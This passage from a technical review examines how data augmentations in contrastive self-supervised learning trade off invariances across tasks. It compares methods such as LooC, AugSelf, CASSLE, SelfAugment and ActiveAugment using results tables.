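| Trained with labels | 72.3 | 83.7 |

Adding rotation lowered performance by 18 points on the orientation task and 1.6 points on objects. Someone who checked only the object classes would have missed the larger drop.

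The third row is a control in which the two views of a photograph always have the same angle, so the loss never rewards the network for ignoring orientation. This recovered only 2 of the 18 points, and object accuracy fell further. Xiao and colleagues conclude that changing the mix of input images cannot fix the problem. The result also counts against the simplest explanation, that the network loses orientation because matching the pairs requires it to. Perhaps ordinary MoCo does well because it trains only on upright photographs, so a sideways one produces unusual outputs that a probe can easily pick out. A network trained on photographs at every angle would not have this advantage. Xiao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

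### One embedding space for each augmentation

Their remedy, Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning (LooC), attaches several projection heads to one encoder, whereas SimCLR and MoCo use a single head. The first head's output space is trained as usual to be invariant to all the augmentations. Each of the other spaces is trained to stay sensitive to a different augmentation and invariant to the rest.

For example, suppose the two augmentations are rotation and colour. The program turns a photograph of a tulip by 90 degrees and tints it red, then makes three more views to compare with this one:

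| View | Angle | Tint | General space | Rotation space | Colour space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180° | Green | Partner | Negative | Negative |
| 2 | 90° | Blue | Not used | Partner | Negative |
| 3 | 270° | Red | Not used | Negative | Partner |

The loss in the rotation space is InfoNCE with extra negatives:

$$-\log \frac{E_{\text{same angle}}}{E_{\text{same angle}} + E_{\text{other angles}} + E_{\text{other images}}}$$

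Each E sums the same exponentials as SimCLR's loss, over the views of that kind. To lower this loss, the rotation head has to separate two views of the same tulip by their angle, which it can do only if the encoder's output contains the angle. The colour head likewise requires the tint, so the encoder has to keep both. After training, Xiao and colleagues discard the heads and keep the encoder. In the LooC++ variant, each head has its own copy of the encoder's last block of layers, and the representation joins the outputs of all these blocks.

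They tested the networks on 1,010 species from iNaturalist, 200 species of birds, and 102 kinds of flowers with ten labelled images each:

| Accuracy (%) | iNaturalist | Birds | Flowers | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 36.2 | 36.7 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| LooC, space for rotation | 40.0 | 38.8 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| LooC, spaces for colour and rotation | 44.0 | 39.6 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| LooC++, spaces for colour and rotation | 46.1 | 39.3 | 78.8 | 81.2 |

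The large gains on iNaturalist in this table are over a version of MoCo trained without rotation. Xiao and colleagues also compared the two methods with identical augmentations (colour, rotation and a randomised texture). MoCo then reached 39.5% on iNaturalist and LooC 41.7%, and the two were nearly level on flowers (81.1% and 81.4%). So more than half of LooC's gain over ordinary MoCo in that comparison came from the extra augmentations rather than the separate spaces.

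Even when the task is the same, an invariance can also help on one set of test images and hurt on another. On photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints, LooC with rotation scored 34.2%, against 29.2% for MoCo. On images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, it scored 42.7%, against 48.2% for MoCo. Randomising texture instead helped more on the corrupted images, where it scored 51.3%, than on the unusual viewpoints, where it scored 30.1%.

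### Measuring invariance and relating it to tasks

A probe shows what information a network has kept. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) measured invariance more directly, as the cosine similarity between the representations of an image and its altered copy. The study trained three ResNet-50 networks with MoCo v2 on ImageNet. The default network used all the usual augmentations, the *spatial* network only crops and horizontal flips, and the *appearance* network only colour jitter, greyscale and blur.

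| What changes in the image | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Vertical flip | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hue | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Blur | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Viewpoint, in real photographs | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Exposure, in real photographs | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The spatial network never trained on rotated images, but it was the least sensitive to rotation. Invariance spreads to related alterations, and to some extent to real changes in how a photo was taken. Choosing crops to help object recognition therefore also makes a network less sensitive to several other changes, including rotation. The default network usually fell between the two specialised ones, because networks that became more invariant to one family of alterations became less invariant to the other.

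Ericsson and Gouk then froze the networks and trained linear models for several tasks. In the last three rows of the next table, the task is to predict the positions of facial features or body joints, and the score is the share of variation that the model explains.

| Task | Untrained network | Default | Spatial | Appearance | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
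| Flowers | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Facial features (300W) | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Facial features (CelebA) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Body joints | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

On flowers, the appearance network did no better than an untrained one. On the 300W faces it did best of all, while the spatial network did worse than an untrained one. One would expect this if crops and flips teach a network to ignore where things are. The network trained on ImageNet's labels was the best at recognising flowers, but it did as badly as the spatial network on the faces.

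The default network, which trained with colour jitter, was better at flowers than the spatial network (0.83 against 0.74) even though it was much less sensitive to hue. The flower results therefore do not show that colour invariance is harmful overall. The colour shortcut probably explains the default network's advantage. Without jitter, a network learns less about shapes, and this seems to hurt flower recognition more than losing colour information does. The appearance network was trained without crops, which hurt it on every recognition task.

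Joining the outputs of all three networks gave the best average over six tasks, 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the default network alone. Joining three separately trained default networks gave 0.69, so half of that gain came from having more features. The mixture was clearly better on the 300W faces (0.65 against 0.52). It requires three pretraining runs, and somebody has to divide the augmentations into families first.

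### Gains for one class at the expense of another

Overall accuracy can hide the same conflict within a single task. Bendidi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with several self-supervised methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 100 ImageNet classes, varying one alteration at a time. Overall accuracy barely moved, but the accuracy of individual classes changed considerably. With VICReg, small crops made the network better at recognising caterpillars and worse at recognising crocodiles. They suggest that small crops make the network rely more on texture, which identifies caterpillars. Recognising crocodiles presumably depends more on overall shape. Someone who chooses the crop size by overall accuracy therefore also chooses, without noticing, which of the two classes the network recognises less well.

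To find out how common this is, they tried 20 settings of each alteration and counted the classes whose accuracy moved in the opposite direction to that of at least one other class, meaning a correlation below −0.3 with a p-value below 0.05. Many CIFAR-100 classes met this test when the strength of the hue change varied. The count probably exaggerates the problem, because each class is compared with 99 others, and two or three of them would pass the test by chance even if all the accuracies were unrelated. Bendidi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy a class loses. The caterpillar and crocodile curves are better evidence, since they come from repeated runs and show the size of the change.

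Supervised training has the same problem, which Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) address in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*. In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out that supervised training with augmentations makes a network lose information about the alterations. They pretrained a ResNet-50 with labels on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without AugSelf, an addition that makes the network keep some of that information. AugSelf improved accuracy on 9 of 11 new tasks, raising it from 76.1% to 78.2% on flowers and from 53.9% to 55.8% on food. These gains are small, but they indicate that labels do not prevent a network from losing information that other tasks need.

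### Cells, the aurora, music and meteors

People can usually see whether an alteration changes the class of a photograph. This is much harder to judge for scientific images, and the standard augmentations can do more damage to them.

Bendidi and colleagues worked with microscope images of untreated cells and cells treated with one of three drugs. They cut out a square around each cell nucleus, trained a network with MoCo v2 and split its representations into two clusters. They measured how well the clusters matched treated and untreated cells, again using adjusted mutual information.

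| Augmentations | Nocodazole | Cytochalasin B | Taxol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts, colour jitter and slight random crops | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Shifts, colour jitter and strong rotations | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Two sets of augmentations, each with its own loss | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

("Shifts" stands for affine transformations, which can also scale and skew an image.) Replacing slight crops with strong rotations about doubled the score for two of the drugs. Bendidi and colleagues explain that a crop can cut off relevant features at the side of a cell. They based the third row on earlier runs. In those runs, one set of augmentations, which included random crops, had grouped images by cell number and size. Another, with a crop fixed on the central cell, had separated some of the drug's effects on cell shape. Training with the losses for both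 sets together gave the best result. They credit expert knowledge for this, but the experts had also seen which clusters each set produced, so part of the improvement may come from tuning to the task.

Johnson, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification*, used SimCLR on 5,824 photographs of the night sky, keeping only random crops and a top-to-bottom flip. They ruled out the usual left-to-right flip because the position of the aurora matters for studying its causes. Linear classifiers on these representations reached 90.9%, compared with 84.7% for a supervised ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Colour distortion improved classification somewhat but made the representations worse for clustering, so they left it out. They give no figures for that comparison.

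Music allows a cleaner test because some alterations change a label by a known amount. Shifting the pitch of a recording changes its key, and stretching it in time changes its tempo. In *Leave-One-EquiVariant*, Guinot, Quinton and Fazekas (2024) pretrained networks on three-second excerpts and trained small classifiers on the frozen representations. They scored tagging, which means assigning labels such as genre, by the probability, in per cent, that a recording with a given tag ranks above one without it.

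| Added to the basic augmentations | Tagging | Key | Tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.7 | 57.4 | 70.4 |
| Pitch shifting | 90.1 | 16.7 | 72.1 |
| Time stretching | 90.3 | 64.7 | 36.0 |
| Both | 90.6 | 15.9 | 65.1 |
| Both, with separate spaces | 90.5 | 40.0 | 70.0 |

Each alteration slightly improved tagging and greatly damaged the task that depends on what it changes. The last row is an adaptation of LooC. The program records which alterations each excerpt received, and in the pitch space it counts two excerpts as partners only if neither had its pitch shifted. This recovered nearly all of the loss on tempo and a little over half of the loss on key. Training without pitch shifting was still better for finding the key. Guinot and colleagues have no firm explanation for why time stretching did far less damage to tempo when the network also trained with pitch shifting.

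Meteor radar is harder still, since hardly any standard augmentation makes physical sense. *Implicit Data Synthesis for Contrastive Unsupervised Data Augmentation* (Kage, Hedges and colleagues, 2026) describes radar images with time on one axis and altitude on the other, where the slope of a meteor's track gives its velocity. Rotating the image changes that velocity, and mirroring it can make the meteor appear to climb out of the atmosphere. Jittering the brightness is also meaningless, because brightness depends on the meteor's size.

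Their solution is to leave the image alone and disturb the network. One fully connected layer of the encoder normally computes $\sigma(Wh)$ from its input h and its weights W. During training it instead computes

$$\sigma\big((W + \lambda)\,h\big)$$

where λ is a table of small random numbers, drawn afresh each time. Running the same image through the network twice gives two slightly different outputs, which serve as the positive pair. With no noise the two outputs would be identical, and with too much noise they would have nothing in common. After training, the noise is set to zero.

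They tested this on simulated radar images, with a classifier that decides whether an image contains a meteor. One alternative used flips and rotations. Another, designed for radar, removed a random band of frequencies from each image. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the networks.

| Network | Flips and rotations | Removed frequencies | Noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 16 × 16 pixels | 80.8 | 71.7 | 85.2 |
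| Small, 128 × 128 pixels | 75.2 | 51.7 | 73.8 |
| Small, 256 × 256 pixels | 66.5 | 52.8 | 71.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.2 | 93.7 | 86.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 93.7 | 94.3 |

Noise in the weights worked better than flips and rotations for five of the six small networks, but the ResNet-18 did much better when frequencies were removed. Kage and colleagues suspect that disturbing a single layer has too weak an effect in deeper networks.

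The test also does not measure the harm that motivated the method. A rotated meteor track is still a meteor track, so rotation does not change whether one is present. A task that asked for the meteor's velocity would show whether rotation destroys useful information, but the test did not include one. In the example of the eight circles and squares, noise in the weights pairs each image only with itself, so it rules out none of the 256 labellings. Whatever these networks learn about meteors must come from the images, the architecture and the pressure to keep different images apart.

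### Keeping the information in the encoder

The other remedies keep the standard augmentations and change what the encoder retains. AugSelf, the addition that Lee and colleagues applied to supervised networks, does this with a prediction task. The program that alters an image knows exactly what it did, for example how far it raised the brightness and where it placed the crop. Lee and colleagues write these settings as a list of numbers ω. A small extra network φ receives the representations of both views and predicts the difference between their settings. For crops and colour, the total loss is

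$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert \phi(f(v_1), f(v_2)) - (\omega_1 - \omega_2)\big\rVert^2$$

where λ is now a constant that sets the weight of the second term. For example, if the centre of one crop lies 30% of the way across the photograph and the other 70%, the target for that number is −0.4. The encoder cannot discard position and colour completely, because φ would then have nothing to base its prediction on.

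With SimSiam trained on STL-10, AugSelf raised accuracy on flowers from 59.2% to 72.2%. Lee and colleagues also shuffled the red, green and blue channels of an image and trained a probe to recognise which of the six orders they had used. The probe was right 24.7% of the time with ordinary SimSiam and 60.5% with AugSelf, against 16.7% for guessing. Adding random rotation cut SimSiam's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.7 points, but by only 0.4 points when AugSelf also predicted the rotation.

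A network trained only to predict the colour changes, without matching views, scored 54.4% on flowers, close to SimSiam's 59.2%, but only 63.4% on CIFAR-10, against 82.4% for SimSiam. So flower recognition relies heavily on the colour information that matching tends to remove, while object recognition depends much more on the matching.

AugSelf needs only two views of each image, whereas LooC needs four for two augmentations. But AugSelf assumes that numbers can describe every augmentation, which Lee and colleagues note would be difficult for those made by a generative network.

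*Augmentation-aware Self-supervised Learning with Conditioned Projector* (Przewięźlikowski, Pyla et al., 2023) introduces CASSLE, which leaves the loss function unchanged but gives the projection head the augmentation settings as an extra input. In SimCLR, the head receives only the representation, so two views with different tints are easiest to match if the encoder has already removed the tint. In CASSLE, the head also receives 14 numbers that describe the crop, colour change, blur and so on. It can use them to correct for the tint, but only if the encoder has kept the affected features, because the numbers contain no information about the photograph.

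To check that the head used these numbers, the team replaced the settings of one view with random ones in 5,000 positive pairs. In 92% of cases, the correct settings made the match more likely than the random ones did. They also measured how hard it was to match views at successive layers. The encoder's output was more sensitive to the augmentations with CASSLE than with ordinary MoCo v2 or AugSelf, and most of the invariance appeared only in the head, which is discarded after training. CASSLE still depends on a list of augmentations and their settings, fixed before pretraining.

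### Choosing the invariance after pretraining

AugSelf and CASSLE produce a single representation for all tasks. *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision* (Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues, 2023) instead makes invariance an adjustable setting of the encoder. The encoder receives an image and a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each alteration or family of alterations, where 1 means invariance and 0 means sensitivity. During pretraining, the program picks a random list of zeros and ones for each batch and applies only the alterations marked 1. In a ResNet, a second network turns the list into the encoder's weights. In a vision transformer, the list becomes an extra input alongside the image patches.

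For a new task, the weights stay fixed while training on the task's labels adjusts the linear classifier and the list together, with list values allowed between 0 and 1. This finds a suitable invariance without a separate pretraining run for each candidate set of augmentations. The chosen values looked sensible, with stronger invariances overall for classification tasks, especially to spatial changes, and more moderate ones for tasks about position.

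The next table compares these remedies on a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes, using figures that Przewięźlikowski and colleagues collected or reran. Values are accuracies in per cent, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of variation explained. The comparison is approximate, partly because Lee and colleagues pretrained for 500 epochs and Chavhan and colleagues for 300.

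| Method | Flowers | Birds | CIFAR-10 | Aircraft | Facial features (300W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MoCo v2 | 82.4 | 32.2 | 84.6 | 41.2 | 88.8 |
| AugSelf | 85.7 | 37.0 | 85.3 | 39.5 | 89.5 |
| CASSLE | 86.5 | 36.2 | 86.3 | 42.0 | 88.9 |
| Amortised invariance | 81.3 | 41.4 | 81.3 | not run | 90.0 |

No method was best on every task. Amortised invariance gained 9 points on birds but scored lower on flowers and CIFAR-10. CASSLE beat ordinary MoCo v2 in every comparison, though only slightly on faces.

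The face column also shows how much such comparisons depend on who runs them. Chavhan and colleagues reported 77.3 for AugSelf on 300W, almost 13 points behind their own method. When Przewięźlikowski and colleagues reran AugSelf, it scored 89.5, half a point behind. Chavhan and colleagues also reported a rise from 61.0 to 82.0 on the CelebA faces, which the later comparison did not include. Fine-tuning ordinary MoCo for the same length of time reached 72.1 on CelebA, and its average over ten tasks was close to that of their method (71.5 against 72.7).

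Amortised invariance needs labels from the new task to choose invariances as well as to train the final classifier, while the other two methods need them only for the classifier. It also requires someone to fix a list of alterations before pretraining, because the encoder can vary only the invariances it trained with.

*In-Context Symmetries* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ContextSSL, a method meant to choose the invariance without labels. It places a transformer after the encoder. The transformer reads a series of examples, each consisting of an image, a description of a transformation and the transformed image. It then produces representations that suit those examples, without changing its weights.

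Suppose the program both rotates and recolours an object, but the examples include only the angles. The model can still use orientation to match an image with its transformed copy, because it can account for the rotation. It cannot use colour, because it does not know how much the colour changed. If the examples include the colour changes instead of the angles, colour becomes useful and orientation does not.

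Training this directly caused two problems. The transformer could copy an image it had just read instead of learning what that image had in common with its partner, so the partner was hidden, along with a random 90% of the other examples. The model also tended to ignore the descriptions and become invariant to everything. An additional loss for predicting the transformation prevents this.

The experiments used rendered 3D objects with known angles and colours. The table shows how much of the variation in each a probe could explain:

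| Model | Rotation | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| ContextSSL, no examples | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| ContextSSL, longest series of rotation examples | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| ContextSSL, longest series of colour examples | 0.34 | 0.99 |

Without examples, the model already keeps most of the information about rotation and colour. Rotation examples add hardly any information about rotation and mainly remove information about colour. The control was weaker on CIFAR-10, where crop examples lowered the score for blur from 0.92 to 0.62, and longer series of examples then raised it to 0.69.

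ContextSSL classified the 3D objects with 80.4% accuracy, compared with 85.3% for SimCLR, and it scored the same whether it was given rotation or colour examples. Gupta and colleagues therefore show that a model can switch invariances on request, but not that switching helps it recognise these objects. The examples need no class labels, but whoever assembles them must already know whether the task depends on rotation or on colour, and the model can only switch between transformations used in its pretraining.

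## Where does the label information come from?

Other methods besides ContextSSL depend on someone's knowledge of the task, because augmentations help only if they fit the classes. The fit can come from what the designers knew about objects, from labelled images they used to compare settings, or from the photographs someone collected for training. Some experiments change one of these sources and keep the others fixed.

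### What designers know about objects

Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, state which invariances a labelling calls for. If Y(x) is the correct label of image x, an ideal representation h satisfies

$$h(t(x)) = h(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad Y(t(x)) = Y(x)$$

for every transformation t. When the labels are names of objects, the transformations that leave Y unchanged include a new viewpoint, a new pose, different lighting and *occlusion*, which means that something hides part of the object. Even replacing the object with another of its kind leaves Y unchanged. A cat half hidden by a sofa is still a cat, and so is the neighbour's cat.

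The usual augmentations imitate some of the items on this list. A crop shows a piece of the object, as if something covered the rest. Colour distortion resembles a change of light, and a horizontal flip resembles the same animal facing the other way. None of them can show the cat from behind or replace it with a different cat.

Purushwalkam and Gupta measured how stable the representations of trained networks are under each change. They counted a unit as firing when its output passed a threshold, set so that the unit fired on about as many images as a class contains. They then computed how often the unit kept firing across different versions of an object, such as video frames with more or less of the object covered. The table gives the average for the ten best units per class, as a percentage of the highest possible score. PIRL is a contrastive method that also cuts its crops into a grid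 of small pieces.

| What changes | Trained with labels | MoCo v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Viewpoint | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Direction of the light | 94.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Colour of the light | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Another object of the same kind | 66.1 | 62.5 | 53.0 |

The networks trained without labels beat the supervised network only on occlusion, the change that crops imitate. They fall furthest behind it where no augmentation could help them, as with the differences between one cat and another. A contrastive loss pushes images of two different cats apart, while supervised training pulls them together because they share a label.

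Whether an alteration is safe depends on the classes as well as the images. Mirroring Lao's road sign changes Y if the classes are individual signs, such as "turn left" and "turn right". If the classes are "road sign", "car" and "tree", Y stays the same, and the flip is as safe as it is for cats. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) point out in *AutoAugment* that horizontal flips help on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST's handwritten digits.

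One way to estimate what this knowledge is worth is to take it away and let a network invent the alterations. Han, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Constructive Assimilation*, wrote that no such method had yet beaten expert-designed transformations on images. They reran the viewmaker that Tamkin and colleagues used, alongside SimCLR's standard augmentations:

| Views | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | TinyImageNet (%) |
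|---|---|---|---|
| Two expert-designed | 92.0 | 70.4 | 47.5 |
| Two from the viewmaker | 83.6 | 44.0 | 40.5 |
| Three expert-designed | 91.5 | 70.8 | 47.2 |
| Two expert-designed, one from an image generator | 92.9 | 72.8 | 51.1 |

Replacing the expert's views lowers the score by 7 to 26 points. Part of the loss may arise because the viewmaker can only make small changes to each pixel, while contrastive learning usually needs strong ones. The last row adds a view from a pretrained image generator. The program searches for a generated image that a contrastive network places at a set distance from the original. Adding this view improved the score, and a third expert view did not bring the same gain, so the generated images contain something that the expert's list lacks.

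### Settings chosen by accuracy on labelled images

Knowing that colour doesn't matter doesn't tell you how strongly to distort it. Chen and colleagues chose such settings for SimCLR by training a network with each one and comparing the accuracy of linear probes trained on ImageNet labels. *SelfAugment* (Reed, Metzger and colleagues, 2020) describes this as common practice and adds that the labels often belong to the same images the network trained on as "unlabelled". It counts at least 49 full training runs in the SimCLR study. MoCo v2 then based its own augmentations on SimCLR's results.

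Labels used to choose one of 49 settings can contribute at most log₂ 49 = 5.6 bits to pretraining, less than the roughly 10 bits in a single ImageNet label, which is one of 1,000 classes. Yet a bad setting can lower SimCLR's accuracy by more than 20 points, as cropping without colour distortion does. As with the eight circles and squares, the rest of the information comes from the set of available alterations.

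AutoAugment makes the procedure automatic. It searches over *policies*, each a set of five pairs of operations. The menu has 16 operations, such as rotating, shearing, changing the contrast and inverting the colours, and each comes with one of 11 probabilities and one of 10 strengths. The search repeats four steps:

1. A controller network proposes a policy.
2. A small classifier trains on labelled images altered by that policy.
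3. The program measures the classifier's accuracy on labelled images held back from training.
4. This accuracy serves as the reward that adjusts the controller.

After trying about 15,000 policies, the program combines the best five into one set of 25 pairs. The CIFAR-10 search used 4,000 labelled images and about 5,000 GPU hours. Each pair is one of about 3.1 million possibilities, so the final set can hold at most 540 bits of information from the labels, about as much as 160 CIFAR-10 labels.

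On CIFAR-10, the searches favoured colour changes and almost never inverted the colours. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, inversion, shearing and rotation were among the most common choices. Cubuk and colleagues explain that a digit's colour matters only relative to its background, and that house numbers often appear at a slant. A person could have worked this out without labels, so the searches partly rediscovered prior knowledge.

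The searched policies did contain something beyond the menu. On CIFAR-10, one network had an error of 3.9% with standard augmentation, 3.1% with cutout added, and 2.6% with the searched policy. Policies drawn at random from the same menu averaged 3.1%, no better than cutout. The policy searched on ImageNet also worked on other data, cutting the error on flowers from 6.7% to 4.6% and helping on four other collections. A fixed choice can do harm. With 1,000 labelled house numbers, adding cutout raised the same network's error from 13.2% to 32.5%, presumably because a blank square can hide a digit, while the searched policy lowered it to 8.2%.

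### Choosing without labels

Reed and colleagues asked whether they could score augmentations without labels. They used a linear probe, like the one Xiao and colleagues used, that predicts which of four orientations an image is in and needs no human labelling. The training loss can't serve as the score, because the best representations come at neither its lowest nor its highest values.

To check this test, they compared 61 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 43 on ImageNet, trained with different augmentations and for different lengths of time. The ranking by rotation accuracy closely matched the ranking by linear probe, with rank correlations of 0.97 on CIFAR-10, 0.95 on SVHN and 0.99 on ImageNet (1 is perfect agreement). Two other label-free tests did worse, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 for putting shuffled quarters of an image in order and 0.61 to 0.81 for predicting colours from a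 grey image.

SelfAugment uses the rotation test to pick augmentations. It briefly trains a network with each operation on its own and keeps the best operation as a starting point. It then trains networks with that operation on parts of the data, freezes them, and searches for policies that make held-out views hard to match while leaving their rotation angle easy to predict. It then trains a new network on all the images with the policies it found. The search took 730 GPU hours on ImageNet, less than four full training runs take.

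The table compares the result with MoCo v2's augmentations, which are based on those tuned with labels for SimCLR. The scores are accuracies or average precisions in per cent.

| Test | Best single operation | SelfAugment, no labels | MoCo v2's set, tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.1 | 92.6 | 92.3 |
| SVHN | 89.2 | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| ImageNet | 46.7 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| Places, few labelled scenes | 5.4 | 21.2 | 20.8 |
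| Pascal, finding objects | 47.1 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| COCO, naming objects | 33.6 | 58.7 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet, 1% of labels | 16.0 | 36.2 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet, 10% of labels | 33.6 | 54.1 | 54.9 |

SelfAugment recovers nearly all of the improvement that labelled tuning gives over a single operation. Labelled tuning still does better at finding and naming objects in Pascal and COCO, and on ImageNet when labels are scarce, but by less than two points. When Reed and colleagues replaced rotation accuracy with classification accuracy in a simpler version of their search, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 91.0% with rotation. So for ordinary photographs, the target task's labels are hardly needed to set the strengths of a given list of augmentations.

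It is hard to avoid labels altogether. The 15 augmentation operations came from earlier work on labelled data. Comparisons using labels also showed that predicting rotation is a better test than predicting colour, that a linear layer is better than a deeper one, and that searching for policies that make images hard to match but keep the rotation angle visible works better than three other objectives. Somebody with a new collection of images has to trust that these findings carry over.

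The rotation test also contains a prior, because a network can predict an angle only if objects have a usual way up. Reed and colleagues say that the test cannot work for images that look the same at every angle. It probably also gives lower scores to policies with strong rotations, because these teach a network to ignore the angle. Yet strong rotations helped Bendidi and colleagues separate treated cells from untreated ones.

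### What labels add to a learned view

In an experiment on STL-10, Tian and colleagues compared views chosen with labels to views chosen without them, and changed nothing else. A small network, the generator, transforms each pixel's colours before the program splits the channels into two views. The transformation has to be reversible, so it can't erase the image.

The version without labels trains the generator against two encoders. The encoders learn to match the two views, and the generator learns to make this harder, which reduces the information that the views share. The version with labels adds two classifiers, one for each view, and trains the generator so that both can still identify the object. The generator then stays fixed during the contrastive training, which uses no labels. The table gives the accuracy on STL-10 in per cent, with the variation between runs.

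| What trained the generator | Starting from RGB | Starting from YDbDr |
|---|---|---|
| No generator, original colour channels | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 86.6 ± 0.2 |
| 100,000 unlabelled images | 82.4 ± 3.2 | 84.3 ± 0.5 |
| 5,000 labelled images | 79.9 ± 1.5 | 78.5 ± 2.3 |
| Both | 86.0 ± 0.6 | 87.0 ± 0.3 |

Adding labels to the unlabelled objective raises accuracy by 3.6 points when the generator starts from RGB and by 2.7 points when it starts from YDbDr. Without labels, the generator cannot distinguish the shared information that should be kept from the rest, and with YDbDr, accuracy is lower than with no generator.

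Compared with the original channels, however, the labels add 4.5 points for RGB but only 0.4 for YDbDr, whose design already provided most of the benefit the labels could give.

The third row shows that label information alone is a poor basis for choosing views. The classifiers only require the object to stay recognisable in each view, so the two views can still share a shortcut. Shared shortcuts were probably also the problem with AutoAugment's policy in SimCLR.

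### A 2026 method that chooses for each image

AutoAugment and SelfAugment fix their policies before the final training run. *ActiveAugment* (Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) instead chooses an alteration for every image at every step, based on what the network has not yet learned to handle. It trains with labels, so it shows how far a current supervised method can automate the designer's choices.

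For each image i, the program makes one copy with each alteration k on the menu, at a random strength. It scores each copy by

$$s_{ik} = \frac{d_{ik}}{\bar{d}_k}\, u_{ik}$$

where $d_{ik}$ is how far the alteration moves the image's representation, $\bar{d}_k$ is how far the same alteration moves the images in the batch on average, and $u_{ik}$ is the network's uncertainty about the copy. Suppose blur moves a photograph by 0.05, which is also its average, and leaves the network fairly sure, with an uncertainty of 0.2. Its score is 0.2. If rotation moves the photograph by 0.3 against an average of 0.2, and the uncertainty is 0.6, its score is 0.9. The network then trains on the original and the rotated copy.

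Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi tested this method on eight datasets, four of them medical, with 10 to 800 labelled training images. On test images that had also undergone the alterations, the method beat AutoAugment and two simpler methods, most clearly when there were few labels. On unaltered photographs of everyday objects, it mostly did about as well as the others. On unaltered medical images, it was consistently among the best, which they attribute to the fact that policies like AutoAugment's were tuned for natural photographs. Each unaltered test set has only 100 images, though, so small differences there mean little.

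The score does not measure whether an alteration has changed the class. Flipping a "turn left" sign should also move the representation a long way and make the network's prediction uncertain, so the program would tend to pick the flip and train on it with the wrong label. The paper therefore assumes that people have already used domain knowledge to remove such alterations from the available options. In this respect it does not improve on AutoAugment, from 2018.

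### One object or a whole room

Even a well-chosen crop may not preserve the class, because that also depends on what the photograph contains. SimCLR and MoCo treat two random crops of an image as the same thing, but in a picture of a living room one crop may show a chair and the other a table. If a picture contains seven objects of equal size and each crop shows one of them at random, the two crops show the same object one time in seven, whereas they always do if one object fills the picture.

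Most ImageNet pictures are *object-centric*, meaning that they are framed around one main object. Purushwalkam and Gupta argue that the success of contrastive learning depends on this. To test the claim, they trained a separate MoCo v2 network on each of three sets of about 118,000 images: everyday scenes from COCO, single objects cropped from those scenes, and a tenth of ImageNet. They then probed the networks on Pascal, whose photographs also show several objects, using both the whole images and crops of each object.

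| Training images | Pascal, whole photographs | Pascal, objects cut out | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 | 33.6 |
| Objects cut out of COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 | 38.5 |

Training on scenes gave the best result on whole photographs, where a network can use the setting and the other objects as clues, while training on cut-out objects worked best when the test showed one object at a time. The cut-outs may have done better there only because they looked more like the test images, so Purushwalkam and Gupta also tested whole photographs that contained either a table or a chair. The network trained on cut-outs still scored slightly higher (74.9 against 73.6).

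They suggest video as a better source of pairs, because a filmed object remains the same object as it turns, moves and passes behind things. They tracked regions from frame to frame and used distant frames of the same track as additional positive pairs. Probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 30.3% to 36.5%, and the score for viewpoint invariance rose from 81.6 to 85.0. Pairing whole frames without tracking did not help on ImageNet (29.3%). With tracking, the information that two images share a class comes from following an object over time rather than from the designer's list of augmentations.

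Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, disputed the conclusion about scenes. They trained MoCo v2 on 118,000 images each from ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages, which average 1.7, 7.3 and 8.4 objects per picture, and ran linear probes on more tasks:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Pets | Food | Places | SUN scenes | Pascal |
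|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.1 | 68.9 | 62.2 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 75.8 |
| COCO | 77.4 | 62.6 | 62.0 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 80.9 |
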